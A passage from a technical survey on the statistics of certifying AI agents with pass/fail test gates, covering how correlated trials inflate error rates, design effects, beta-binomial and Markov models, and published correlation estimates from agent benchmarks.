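The middle verdict makes this less severe, because an agent with 24 to 28 passes goes to a human reviewer instead of being blocked. But an agent with a true pass rate of 0.80 reaches the reviewer about 60% of the time, so the outcome depends heavily on what the reviewer can find out that the test did not. The framework also requires more scenarios and a higher pass rate for agents with more autonomy, which is sensible, but it doesn't give numbers for either.

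A third rule applies to agents already working under supervision. The agent asks a person to approve each action of a certain kind, and after ten approvals in a row it may take such actions without asking. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, object that the number ten is arbitrary and propose deriving it from the failure rate the operator will tolerate. The all-pass formula gives 29 runs without a failure for a tolerance of 10%, 59 for 5%, 149 for 2% and 598 for 0.5%.

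On average, an agent needs more than 59 approvals to pass, because one rejection sets the count back to zero. An agent whose failure rate is exactly 5% would need 392 approvals on average before it reached 59 in a row. By the same formula, an agent that fails 1% of the time would need about 81, so the rule mostly delays the agents it is meant to hold back. Those agents still pass eventually if they keep trying, because the 5% error rate applies to a single run of 59 and not to repeated attempts.

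Taneja and Weber also warn against reading too much into the 25.9% figure, which is the highest failure rate that ten clean approvals can't exclude. The chance that the next action fails is probably much lower. It would be 1 in 12, or 8.3%, if every failure rate had been equally likely beforehand. Even a strict limit allows some failures over many actions. An agent allowed to act unsupervised after 598 clean runs may still have a failure rate close to 0.5%. At that rate, 1,000 unsupervised actions produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

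## How correlated trials change the error rates

The error rates in the last section hold only for independent trials. When trials tend to succeed or fail together, the same gate has different error rates. The agent with a 0.70 success rate passes the 9-of-10 gate 14.9% of the time when trials are independent, but it can pass half the time if all ten trials are attempts at a single task.

### What makes trials succeed or fail together

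The most obvious cause of correlation is repeated attempts at one task. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five attempts at the same booking flow.

Trials can be correlated even when the tasks aren't identical. A tester might write one template for a trip with a stopover and fill in twenty pairs of cities. If the agent can't handle stopovers, it fails all twenty, and those failures provide little more evidence than one would. Milletarì and Kundu treat the tested tasks as independent draws from a population and warn that related tasks may need a different statistical model.

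Trials in the same session also share machines and outside services. If the airline's test server goes down for ten minutes, every trial in those ten minutes fails. Differences in computing resources are less visible but also affect results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the set-ups with the most and the fewest resources. If a tester runs every trial on one set-up, its advantage or disadvantage affects all of them, and running more trials on that set-up won't reveal it.

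Trials can also be correlated because one leaves something behind for the next, such as a half-finished booking in the database or a wrong conclusion in the agent's notes. Conventional software has the same problem. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, point out that if nobody resets a program's internal variables between runs, a failure may corrupt them or be a sign that they were already corrupt, and in both cases the next run is more likely to fail. They add that a failure makes it more likely that the computer is overloaded and will fail again.

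The last cause is specific to language models. Some systems generate the opening of a line of reasoning once and then branch several attempts from it. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, note that such attempts are independent only conditional on the shared opening. A bad opening spoils all of them. This correlation affects even the narrow claim about one listed task, for which repeated trials would otherwise be independent. Ten attempts from one opening measure how well the agent does from that opening, and it may generate a better or worse one next time.

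### Why varied difficulty alone does no harm

The binomial formula stayed correct in the two-task population when each trial used a freshly drawn request. This holds for any population, however much its tasks differ in difficulty.

Let $p_i$ be the agent's success rate on the $i$-th task, and let $\mu$ be the average of these rates over the population, which is the agent's true success rate. Write $x_i = 1$ for a pass and $x_i = 0$ for a failure. If the tester draws ten tasks independently, the probability of a particular sequence with $x$ passes in total is

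$$\prod_{i=1}^{10}\mathbb{E}\left[p_i^{x_i}(1-p_i)^{1-x_i}\right] = \mu^{x}(1-\mu)^{10-x}.$$

Each success rate appears only once in the product, so only its average matters, and the right-hand side is the ordinary binomial probability. An agent that always succeeds on 70% of requests and always fails on the other 30% therefore passes the 9-of-10 gate 14.9% of the time, the same rate as an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every request.

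If an agent tries the same task twice, the probability that it passes both trials is the average of $p_i^2$, which equals $\mu^2 + \tau^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success rates across tasks. This probability depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty, unlike the probability of passing a single trial.

The argument requires the tasks to be drawn at random. Suppose the tester always uses the same ten tasks, and the agent always passes seven of them and always fails the other three. Its average over the list is 0.70, but it scores exactly seven every time and never passes the gate. For a fixed list with one trial per task, differences in difficulty make the count less variable than the binomial formula predicts. A shared server or template can also correlate the results of ten different tasks, even if the tester tries each only once.

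### The design effect

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) divides the variation in an agent's results into differences between tasks and inconsistency within a task. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the first part as a share of the total. For pass/fail outcomes the total variance of one trial is $\mu(1-\mu)$, so

$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

It reaches its maximum of 1 if the agent either always or never succeeds on each task.

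The effect on the measured pass rate follows from adding up variances. Suppose a test has $N$ trials in groups of $m$, usually $m$ attempts at each task, and the groups are independent of one another. Let $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$ be the variance of one trial. Two trials in the same group have covariance $\rho\sigma^2$. The number of passes in a group then has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2,$$

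because the group contains $m$ trials and $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different trials. Adding up the $N/m$ groups and dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the measured pass rate $\hat p$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

Without correlation, the variance would be $\sigma^2/N$. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, and dividing $N$ by it gives the *effective number of trials*. At $\rho = 0.5$, five tasks with two trials each have a design effect of 1.5, so the ten trials give the same variance as 6.7 independent ones. One task with ten trials has a design effect of 5.5, which reduces the effective number of trials to 1.8.

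Adding trials to a single group soon stops helping. With one group, the effective number is

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

which rises towards $1/\rho$ as $m$ grows and never exceeds it. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show why by splitting the variance into two terms. The variance within the group shrinks with every further attempt, but the variance between groups stays the same, because all the attempts share one draw. At $\rho = 0.5$, a million attempts at one task tell the tester less about the population than single attempts at two random tasks.

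The ceiling can be very low. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times. On the VerifyBench data, those ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The paper used the formula to extrapolate to any number of judgments and put the ceiling between 1.04 and 3.13 across all the models, prompts and data it studied. The models were judging answers, not attempting tasks, but the same formula applies to repeated attempts.

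### The beta-binomial distribution

The design effect gives the variance of the pass rate, but the error rates of a gate depend on the probability of nine or ten passes. Calculating that requires the whole distribution of success rates across tasks. The usual choice is a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its two parameters follow from the mean and the correlation:

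$$a = \mu\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}, \qquad b = (1-\mu)\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

If the agent attempts one randomly drawn task $m$ times, the number of passes $X$ has a *beta-binomial distribution*:

$$P(X=x) = \binom{m}{x}\frac{B(x+a,\; m-x+b)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, we draw a success rate from the beta distribution and then run $m$ independent trials at that rate. For a test with several tasks, we calculate the distribution for each task and combine them as independent groups.

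The model makes three assumptions. The tasks are independent draws from one population. The trials of a task are independent given the agent's success rate on it, so their order doesn't matter. The success rates follow a beta distribution, an assumption made mostly for convenience. The model is reasonable for fresh attempts at unrelated tasks, but it doesn't describe an agent that carries an error from one trial into the next.

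At $\rho = 0.5$, the parameters are $a = \mu$ and $b = 1-\mu$. For an agent with a true success rate of 0.70, the curve is U-shaped. The agent succeeds more than 90% of the time on about 43% of tasks and less than 10% of the time on about 8%.

### The 9-of-10 gate in three layouts

A tester with a budget of ten trials can try ten tasks once, five tasks twice or one task ten times. The pass mark stays at nine. The table gives the chance of passing in each layout at $\rho = 0.5$.

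| True success rate | Ten tasks, once each | Five tasks, twice each | One task, ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 26.9% |
| 0.70 | 14.9% | 20.6% | 50.0% |
| 0.80 | 37.6% | 40.8% | 64.7% |
| 0.90 | 73.6% | 69.7% | 81.5% |
| 0.95 | 91.4% | 85.7% | 90.5% |
| 0.99 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Effective number of trials | 10 | 6.7 | 1.8 |

Repeating tasks makes the inadequate agent, at 0.70, more likely to pass. Its false-pass rate rises from 14.9% with ten tasks to 20.6% with five tasks run twice each, and to 50.0% with a single task. Repetition does not help the good agent, at 0.95, whose false-fail rate is 8.6% with ten tasks, 14.3% with five and 9.5% with one.

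Repetition flattens the operating characteristic curve. With one task, the result depends mainly on which task the tester draws. An agent at 0.70 nearly always succeeds on many tasks, and drawing one of them is usually enough for a pass. The last column is close to what a gate would give if it required an agent to pass both of two independent trials. That gate would pass an agent 49% of the time at 0.70, 81% at 0.90 and about 90% at 0.95.

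When $\rho = 1$, the agent either always or never passes a given task. Ten attempts at one task then all give the same result, so the chance of a certificate equals the true success rate and the curve is a straight diagonal line. An agent with a true success rate of 0.70 earns a certificate 70% of the time, and one at 0.95 earns it 95% of the time.

This also explains why the false-fail rate rises and then falls as correlation increases. With one task tried ten times, the rate for an agent with a 0.95 success rate climbs from 8.6% for independent trials to about 12% at $\rho = 0.15$, then falls to 9.5% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 5% at $\rho = 1$. Correlation changes how failures are distributed across tests but not the average number per test, which is 0.5 for this agent. A little correlation makes it more likely that two failures land in the same test, which is one more than the gate allows. Strong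 correlation concentrates the failures in a few tests and leaves the others with none, so fewer tests fail.

Running each task twice is particularly hard on a good agent in this gate, because a single difficult task can produce two failures. An agent with a 0.95 success rate has a 12.5% chance of failing both attempts on at least one of the five tasks, which accounts for most of its 14.3% false-fail rate.

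The same bunching helps an agent at exactly 0.90. It averages one failure in ten trials in either layout, but the chance that it has no failures rises from 34.9% with ten different tasks to 74.0% with one task tried ten times. This is because its failures in the one-task layout are concentrated on the tests that happen to use a difficult task. Its overall chance of passing rises from 73.6% to 81.5%. The one-task layout also certifies half of the agents at 0.70, so the higher pass rate at 0.90 doesn't by itself make it a better test.

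A much longer test of one task wouldn't solve the problem, because the tester would measure that task almost perfectly but learn little about the others. If the tester ran the task thousands of times and still required 90% passes, the agent at 0.70 would pass about 43% of the time, because that is the probability of drawing a task on which it succeeds more than 90% of the time. The false-fail rate at 0.95 would settle at about 11%.

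Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe observed this kind of error with Claude Haiku 4.5 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used a pilot sample to choose an answer to each problem, then tested whether the model gave that answer more than half the time. Averaged over the problems, the model gave the chosen answer an estimated 42.5% of the time, so a claim that the average was above half should have failed. But the test succeeded on 24% of the individual problems, compared with the 5% error rate a reader might have expected for the claim about the average. The test was valid for each individual problem, but it would be a mistake to treat a success as evidence about the model's performance on the whole set.

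Certificates for automatic graders can go wrong in a similar way. Gan and colleagues studied a model that judges whether recorded agent attempts failed, and used the exact binomial bound to certify that no more than 20% of its automatic decisions were wrong. In one collection, which had many attempts at each of 32 web tasks and a correlation of 0.80, the model could decide 98% of cases under the certificate. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the model's error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of resamples, although under the certificate this should have happened in at most 5%.

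Calculations that assume independence don't always fail this badly. On collections with milder correlation, the same check exceeded the limit in at most 3.2% of resamples. Gan and colleagues also couldn't make the certificate fail in simulations with a known true error rate. However, the certificate included a strict correction for testing 40 possible thresholds, which left a wide safety margin that a simple gate with one pass mark doesn't have.

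### The same correlation with different error rates

The three-layout calculation relies on the beta curve. Other populations of tasks with the same average and correlation can give the gate very different error rates.

Two more agents also have a true success rate of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.5. The *uneven agent* succeeds 85% of the time on 14 of every 17 tasks and never on the other three. The *specialist* always succeeds on 7 of every 13 tasks and succeeds 35% of the time on the other six. Both agents' success rates across tasks have the same mean (0.70) and variance (0.105) as those of the agent with the beta curve. The table shows how often each agent passes when the tester draws one task and repeats it.

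| Agent at 0.70, with $\rho = 0.5$ | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 29 of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta curve | 50.0% | 38.2% | 28.0% |
| Uneven agent | 44.8% | 16.2% | 0.7% |
| Specialist | 53.9% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

The two agents have fairly similar results on the 9-of-10 gate, but not on the all-pass gates. The uneven agent isn't perfect at any task, so 29 attempts at any one task will almost certainly include a failure. The specialist is perfect on more than half of all tasks, so it can pass any number of trials on one of them even though it does badly on others.

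The differences disappear if the tester tries each task at most twice. The probabilities of two passes, one pass and no passes depend only on the average success rate and the correlation, so all three agents pass the five-task layout 20.6% of the time. With three or more trials per task, the probabilities also depend on the shape of the distribution. A tester who has only an estimate of $\rho$ can therefore calculate the error rates for pairs, but must assume or measure the shape for larger groups.

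All of these figures also use $\rho = 0.5$ for every agent. A real agent at 0.95 may not have the same correlation as one at 0.70, so a tester comparing two agents may need to estimate $\rho$ separately for each.

### What software engineers learned about dependent tests

Engineers who tested control software faced the same problem decades before language models. A program that flies a spacecraft or monitors a reactor receives inputs that change gradually. If the inputs enter a region where the program fails, they may stay there for many consecutive steps, so the failures cluster.

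Strigini (1996), in *On Testing Process Control Software for Reliability Assessment*, examined the effects of correlation between successive failures. Reasons to expect such correlation include corrupted internal state and an environment that becomes more demanding over time. Chen and Mills (1996), in *A binary Markov process model for random testing*, proposed replacing the binomial formula with a Markov model, in which the chance that a run fails depends on whether the previous run failed. They derived the probability of any number of failures under the model and showed that, in general, a tester can't ignore correlation when estimating reliability. Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi (1999) developed a broader framework that describes clusters of failures more precisely.

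Drawing on the two 1996 papers, Strigini and Littlewood explained that if test runs are positively correlated and the tester assumes independence, the estimated failure rate in operation will be too optimistic. In a gate, this happens because a poor agent produces a clean or nearly clean test more often than the binomial formula predicts. The measured pass rate is still correct on average, but the tester places too much confidence in it.

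Correlation in operation has the opposite effect on a forecast of uninterrupted success. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 0.95 and a customer sends the same kind of request ten times. If the outcomes are independent, the agent handles all ten correctly 60% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 and the beta curve, it does so 86% of the time. Strigini and Littlewood conclude that if both the tests and the later work are correlated, the forecast may be too high or too low.

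They also describe a problem much like repeating one booking request. Some space missions may have a high failure rate and others a low one, for reasons no one knows. A tester who simulates only a few long missions may choose only easy ones. They advise running enough different missions for both kinds to appear in the sample.

When the result of one trial affects the next, a Markov process is a better model than the beta-binomial. The statistician Jerome Klotz introduced a version in 1973 with two parameters, the overall failure rate $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a trial fails if the previous one failed. The trials are independent if $\lambda = x$, and failures cluster if $\lambda > x$.

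When an agent fails 30% of its trials and $\lambda$ is 0.65, the correlation between neighbouring trials is 0.5. The agent fails 15% of the time after a pass and 65% of the time after a failure. It passes the 9-of-10 gate 31.4% of the time, about twice the rate for independent trials but well below the 50.0% for ten attempts at one task. The correlation halves with each additional step between trials, so trials far apart are almost independent. In a long test the design effect levels off at 3, and the effective number of trials keeps growing instead of stopping at $1/\rho$. A tester therefore needs to know how long a shared cause lasts as well as how strong it is.

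### Certifying without assuming independence

Klotz's model still requires a value for $\lambda$, which a tester may not know. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow the tester to be unsure about the correlation. In a Bayesian assessment, the tester starts with probabilities for the possible failure rates and updates them with the test results. Salako and Zhao also ask for the probabilities that the tests are positively correlated and that they are negatively correlated, but the tester doesn't have to say how strong the correlation would be or which failure rates it would go with.

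Many sets of beliefs are consistent with so little information. For tests without failures, Salako and Zhao prove a formula for the lowest confidence, under any of these sets, that the failure rate is below a required limit. This is a lower bound on the tester's confidence, provided that the stated beliefs and Klotz's model are correct.

The example uses a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, the target for a secondary safety subsystem at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Three hypothetical assessors begin with between 60% and 83% confidence that the software meets the limit. Each also gives a 5% probability to positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation. At first, the cautious calculation and the usual one give almost the same confidence. As tests without failures accumulate, confidence approaches certainty under the usual calculation, but under the cautious one it rises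 more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero.

The fall seems paradoxical, but it follows from the probability of a clean test. In Klotz's model, software with failure rate $x$ completes $n$ demands without failing with probability

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is $(1-x)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as the test gets longer. If $\lambda = 1$, it stays at $1-x$ however long the test is, because the software either fails every trial or none. A very long clean run therefore favours extreme correlation over independence. In the worst case that Salako and Zhao consider, only software that breaks the limit has this extreme correlation, so a very long clean run is also evidence that the software breaks the limit.

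Salako and Zhao prove that the fall to zero happens whenever the tester gives positive correlation any probability above zero. Doubts about negative correlation make no visible difference when there are no failures, since negatively correlated tests would be unlikely to produce a long clean run. The result depends heavily on taking the worst case, so a tester with good reason to rule out extreme correlation would not have to accept it. Salako and Zhao also report preliminary results in which the two calculations agree much better if the tester gives some probability to the software having no faults. That assumption is hard to defend for an agent that sometimes fails a task it has already passed.

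Salako and Zhao's next paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2023), extends the method to tests with failures. They find that a test with some failures can occasionally justify more confidence than one with none. One plausible reason is that isolated failures, each followed by successes, are evidence against clustering. Even so, each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed to support the same claim. Salako and Zhao also identify a minimum level of confidence that the assessor needs before testing begins, below which even favourable results eventually reduce confidence in the system.

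## How strongly the trials of real agents are correlated

The examples in the last section assumed a correlation of 0.5. Most published estimates for repeated attempts at one task lie between 0.4 and 0.8, so 0.5 was reasonable but perhaps slightly low. But the estimates come from quite different designs, and some published coefficients with the same name measure something else.

### Sixty-four attempts at each question

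The most heavily repeated test is in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan and colleagues, December 2025), where most models attempted each question 64 times. The paper used GAIA, which has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty that call for reasoning and tools such as web search, and a random sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents. Another language model compared the answers with the correct ones, and an attempt that crashed or ran past 120 seconds counted as a failure.

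The correlations ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES. The abstract gives 0.712 as the top of the FRAMES range, but the results include a higher value for GPT-4o with web search. The table uses the design effect formula from the last section to convert some of these correlations into effective numbers of trials.

| Questions | Agent | Success rate | Correlation | Trials | Design effect | Effective trials |
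|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53) | GPT-4o with search | 22.7% | 0.561 | 3,392 | 36.3 | 93 |
| GAIA level 1 (53) | GPT-5 with search | 62.3% | 0.774 | 3,392 | 49.8 | 68 |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | GPT-4o with search | 23.2% | 0.662 | 5,504 | 42.7 | 129 |
| GAIA level 2 (86) | GPT-5 with search | 54.2% | 0.745 | 5,504 | 47.9 | 115 |
| GAIA level 3 (26) | GPT-4o with search | 6.6% | 0.304 | 1,664 | 20.2 | 83 |
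| GAIA level 3 (26) | GPT-5 with search | 44.2% | 0.629 | 1,664 | 40.6 | 41 |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-5 with search | 77.3% | 0.496 | 3,200 | 32.2 | 99 |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o with search | 63.5% | 0.735 | 3,200 | 47.3 | 68 |
| FRAMES (100) | o4-mini deep research | 74.6% | 0.664 | 800 | 5.6 | 142 |

Almost all of the repeated attempts add little evidence about how an agent would do on new questions. The agent in the last row made only eight attempts per question, to save money, but its 800 trials covered 100 questions and provide more evidence than the 3,200 trials that covered 50. Even unlimited attempts at one question would provide at most as much evidence as single attempts at 3.3 new questions at the lowest correlation in the table, and 1.3 at the highest.

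The design effects are so large mainly because there were 64 attempts per question. At a correlation of 0.774, two attempts per question would give a design effect of only 1.8. A published design effect therefore means little without the number of trials per task.

Mustahsan and colleagues give two formulas for the uncertainty of a success rate, and the two disagree badly. For $n$ questions with $T$ attempts at each, the first standard error is

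$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}{nT}},$$

which treats all the trials as independent. A later formula gives the variance as

$$\frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{w}{nT},$$

where $\tau^2$ is again the variance of the success rates between questions and $w$ is the average variance between attempts at the same question.

For GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA level, $\tau^2$ is 0.160 and $w$ is about 0.094. The first formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 41.8% to 46.6%, and the second gives one from 28.8% to 59.6%. The published interval, 28.1% to 60.4%, is close to the second, so it accounts for the correlation. A reader who copied the first formula would report an interval about a seventh as wide as the published one. The first formula also overstates the benefit of repetition, because it implies that making five attempts per question instead of one cuts the standard error by 55%, when the actual reduction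 for this agent is about 16%.

### Seven collections of agent trials

Gan and colleagues measured the correlation in seven collections of recorded agent attempts, which they had assembled to test automatic graders. The figures below are for the part of each collection they set aside for testing.

| Collection | Trials | Tasks | Success rate | Correlation | Design effect | Effective trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
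| Customer-service dialogues (τ²-bench) | 1,280 | 84 | 48% | 0.25 | 5.0 | 257 |
| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 34% | 0.43 | 17.6 | 30 |
| Live web benchmarks | 200 | 68 | 26% | 0.49 | 2.2 | 91 |
| Simple web tasks, weak agents | 512 | 32 | 16% | 0.80 | 13.0 | 39 |
| Simple web tasks, frontier agents | 256 | 32 | 26% | 0.81 | 6.7 | 38 |
| Code repair (OpenHands) | 899 | 382 | 45% | 0.64 | 2.0 | 459 |
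| Code repair, several languages | 21 | 7 | 24% | 0.00 | 1.0 | 21 |

The terminal sessions are the most extreme case. Their 520 trials, about 40 attempts at each of 13 tasks, provide about as much information as 30 independent trials. The two collections of simple web tasks provide almost the same amount of information as each other, although one has twice as many trials, because both cover 32 tasks.

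The correlation of zero in the last row is weak evidence that code repair trials are independent. It comes from only 21 trials of seven tasks, and a sample this small could easily give an estimate of zero even if the true correlation were 0.3 or 0.4. The larger code repair collection has a correlation of 0.64.

Some of these correlations also combine attempts by different agents. In the live web collection, each group consists of different agents' attempts at the same task, and each collection of simple web tasks combines two agents. Results from different agents probably agree less than repeated results from one agent, so the correlation for a single agent may well be higher than these figures.

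The effective numbers describe how precisely each collection measures a success rate. Kaur warns that putting one into a binomial formula gives only a rough approximation, so calculating a gate's error rates still requires something like the beta-binomial model.

### Why a consistent agent makes repeats redundant

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a sign of reliability, rating 0.75 or more as good and anything below 0.50 as poor. But for a tester who wants to certify performance on new tasks, a high correlation means that most repeats of the same task added little information.

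Both readings are correct. If an agent always gets the same result on the same task, a customer who has seen it handle a request once can rely on it to do so again, and a tester learns nothing new from having it repeat the request.

The correlation is an awkward measure of consistency, however, because it also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. A more direct measure is the probability that two attempts at the same task disagree, which is $2\mu(1-\mu)(1-\rho)$. On the hardest GAIA level, two attempts by GPT-4o disagree 9% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-5. Yet the paper concludes that GPT-5 is much more consistent, because its correlation is 0.629 and GPT-4o's is 0.304. GPT-4o is predictable at that level because it fails almost every question, and its correlation is low because its success rate varies little between questions.

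### Agents tested in 2026

Several newer studies ran agents repeatedly without reporting a correlation, but their results are enough to calculate one or at least narrow its range.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three computer-use agents three times on each OSWorld task and published the average success rate and the share of tasks passed all three times. The correlation depends on the probability that an agent passes a task on both of two attempts, and these figures give a range for that probability.

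*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, ran OpenAI's Astra model at low reasoning effort five times on each of 50 tasks, with a different task seed each time. Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in none on the other six.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. They report a correlation of 0.78 between trials for scores that include partial credit. Their counts of full passes imply a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82.

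*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 scenarios. This mid-range model was chosen to expose variation. The agent passed 15 scenarios in every run, failed one in every run, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

| Agent | Tasks | Runs | Success rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OSWorld | 3 | 58% | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld | 3 | 70% | 0.57 to 0.78 |
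| Kimi 2.5 | OSWorld | 3 | 51% | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| Astra, low effort | cua-speedrun | 5 | 87% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agents' Last Exam | 5 | 19% | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| GLM-5.1 | AgentLens | 5 | 57% to 87% | 0.13 to 0.60 |

The range for GLM-5.1 is so wide because the published counts don't show whether the agent passed the 16 variable scenarios once in five runs or four times. If a tester reports only how many tasks varied, readers can't calculate the correlation.

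Agents with similarly high success rates can also differ in how correlated their trials are. Astra's 250 trials provide about as much information as 53 independent ones, barely more than a single trial of each of the 50 tasks would. When the same model used a faster interface to the computer, its success rate was again about 87%, but its correlation fell to 0.83.

The strongest recent agents still pass some runs and fail others on many tasks. Sediqin and colleagues also examined five runs of each agent on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed results on 27% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 42%.

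### Correlation between configurations

Some papers calculate an intraclass correlation from trials grouped by something other than task. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave a coding agent four scientific tasks and varied its model, time limit, instructions and other settings. This produced 432 configurations per task, and they ran each one five times. Across the four tasks, 42% of configurations finished in some runs but not in others.

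Among completed runs, differences between configurations explained 39% of the variance in scores, and the rest was variation between reruns of the same configuration. Excluding runs that made no genuine attempt at the task raised the share to 46%. This share is an intraclass correlation, but here it measures how well a single run distinguishes one configuration from another. Averaging five runs raises the reliability from 0.46 to 0.81, which is why Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs for comparing configurations.

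Similarly, *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace in which agents run businesses, reports a correlation of 0.626 among ten runs of the same model. This correlation measures how much of the variation in final wealth comes from the choice of model. Using 0.626 or 0.46 in the design effect for repeated booking requests would produce a plausible-looking number that is irrelevant to the test.

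An agent's configuration does matter for what a certificate covers. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and separated the model's effect from that of the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rankings of complete agents had a reliability of at least 0.935. For the underlying models, across different scaffolds, the reliability was between 0.148 and 0.841, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. These results concern rankings, not success rates, but they are a good reason to certify a model and its scaffold together. A test with one scaffold does not measure how the model would do with another, however many tasks it includes.

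### Estimating the correlation from a pilot

A tester can estimate the correlation for a particular agent by running a pilot in which it attempts each task at least twice. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a simple method. Suppose there are $G$ tasks with $m$ trials each, and the agent passes a share $\hat p_i$ of its trials on task $i$. The average variance within a task is

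$$\hat w = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{m}{m-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i).$$

If $s^2$ is the sample variance of the $\hat p_i$, the variance between tasks and the correlation are

$$\hat\tau^2 = s^2-\frac{\hat w}{m}, \qquad \hat\rho=\frac{\hat\tau^2}{\hat\tau^2+\hat w}.$$

For Astra on the 50 computer tasks, $\hat w$ is 0.008, and only the two tasks with four passes in five contribute to it. The sample variance $s^2$ is 0.1074, so $\hat\tau^2$ is 0.1058 and the correlation is 0.93.

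It is easy to forget to subtract $\hat w/m$, the part of the spread in measured success rates that is due to luck. This part is large when there are few trials per task. Mustahsan and colleagues do not subtract it. Their estimate for GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA level falls from 0.686 with two attempts per question to 0.629 with 64, and they recommend 8 to 16 attempts, or at least 32 for hard questions, for the estimate to stabilize. But subtracting the luck from the two-attempt estimate gives 0.628 without any more attempts. The correction works on five of the six combinations of model and level. It fails for GPT-4o on the hardest level, where the agent passes so rarely that two attempts per question produce few successes.

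The number of tasks limits the precision much more than the number of repeats. For two trials per task, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{G}\left[(1-\rho)(1-2\rho)+\frac{\rho(2-\rho)}{2\mu(1-\mu)}\right]}.$$

The table gives its value when the true correlation is 0.5.

| Tasks, two trials each | Agent at 0.70 | Agent at 0.90 | Agent at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
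| 10 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

In a pilot with two trials of each of 20 tasks, and an agent that passes 70% of trials, the estimated correlation could easily be 0.1 or 0.9 when the true value is 0.5. Ten trials of one task would be equivalent to 5.3 independent trials if the correlation were 0.1, but only 1.1 if it were 0.9. The problem is worse for good agents because they rarely fail. An agent that passes 95% of trials has a 22% chance of passing all 40 in the pilot, and the tester then can't estimate the correlation.

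Running each problem more than two or three times improves the estimate of the correlation only a little. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 16 models that each solved 99 programming problems five times, giving a single answer each time rather than working as agents. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. A pilot with two or three runs on half the problems predicted the correlation on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced the error to 0.08.

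### Shared faults that the estimate misses

An estimate based on repeating each task measures the correlation between trials of the same task but misses any correlation between similar tasks. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 30 language models on maintenance questions generated from a set of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. Answers to questions from the same rule had correlations between 0.872 and 0.914, and the design effect was about 40. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

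A fault that affects a whole run, such as an outage, can make many different tasks fail together. If it strikes one run in five, it also makes trials of the same task disagree, which lowers the estimated correlation and makes the trials look more independent than they are. If every run has the same fault, all the success rates fall, but the fault can't be detected from the estimated correlation.

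Some versions of the coefficient remove such effects. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests agents on engineering design, uses a "consistency" version that first subtracts the average difference between runs. If one run scores ten points lower on every task, this coefficient doesn't change. It is suitable for checking whether the same tasks stay difficult, but the ten-point drop would affect a gate with a fixed pass mark.

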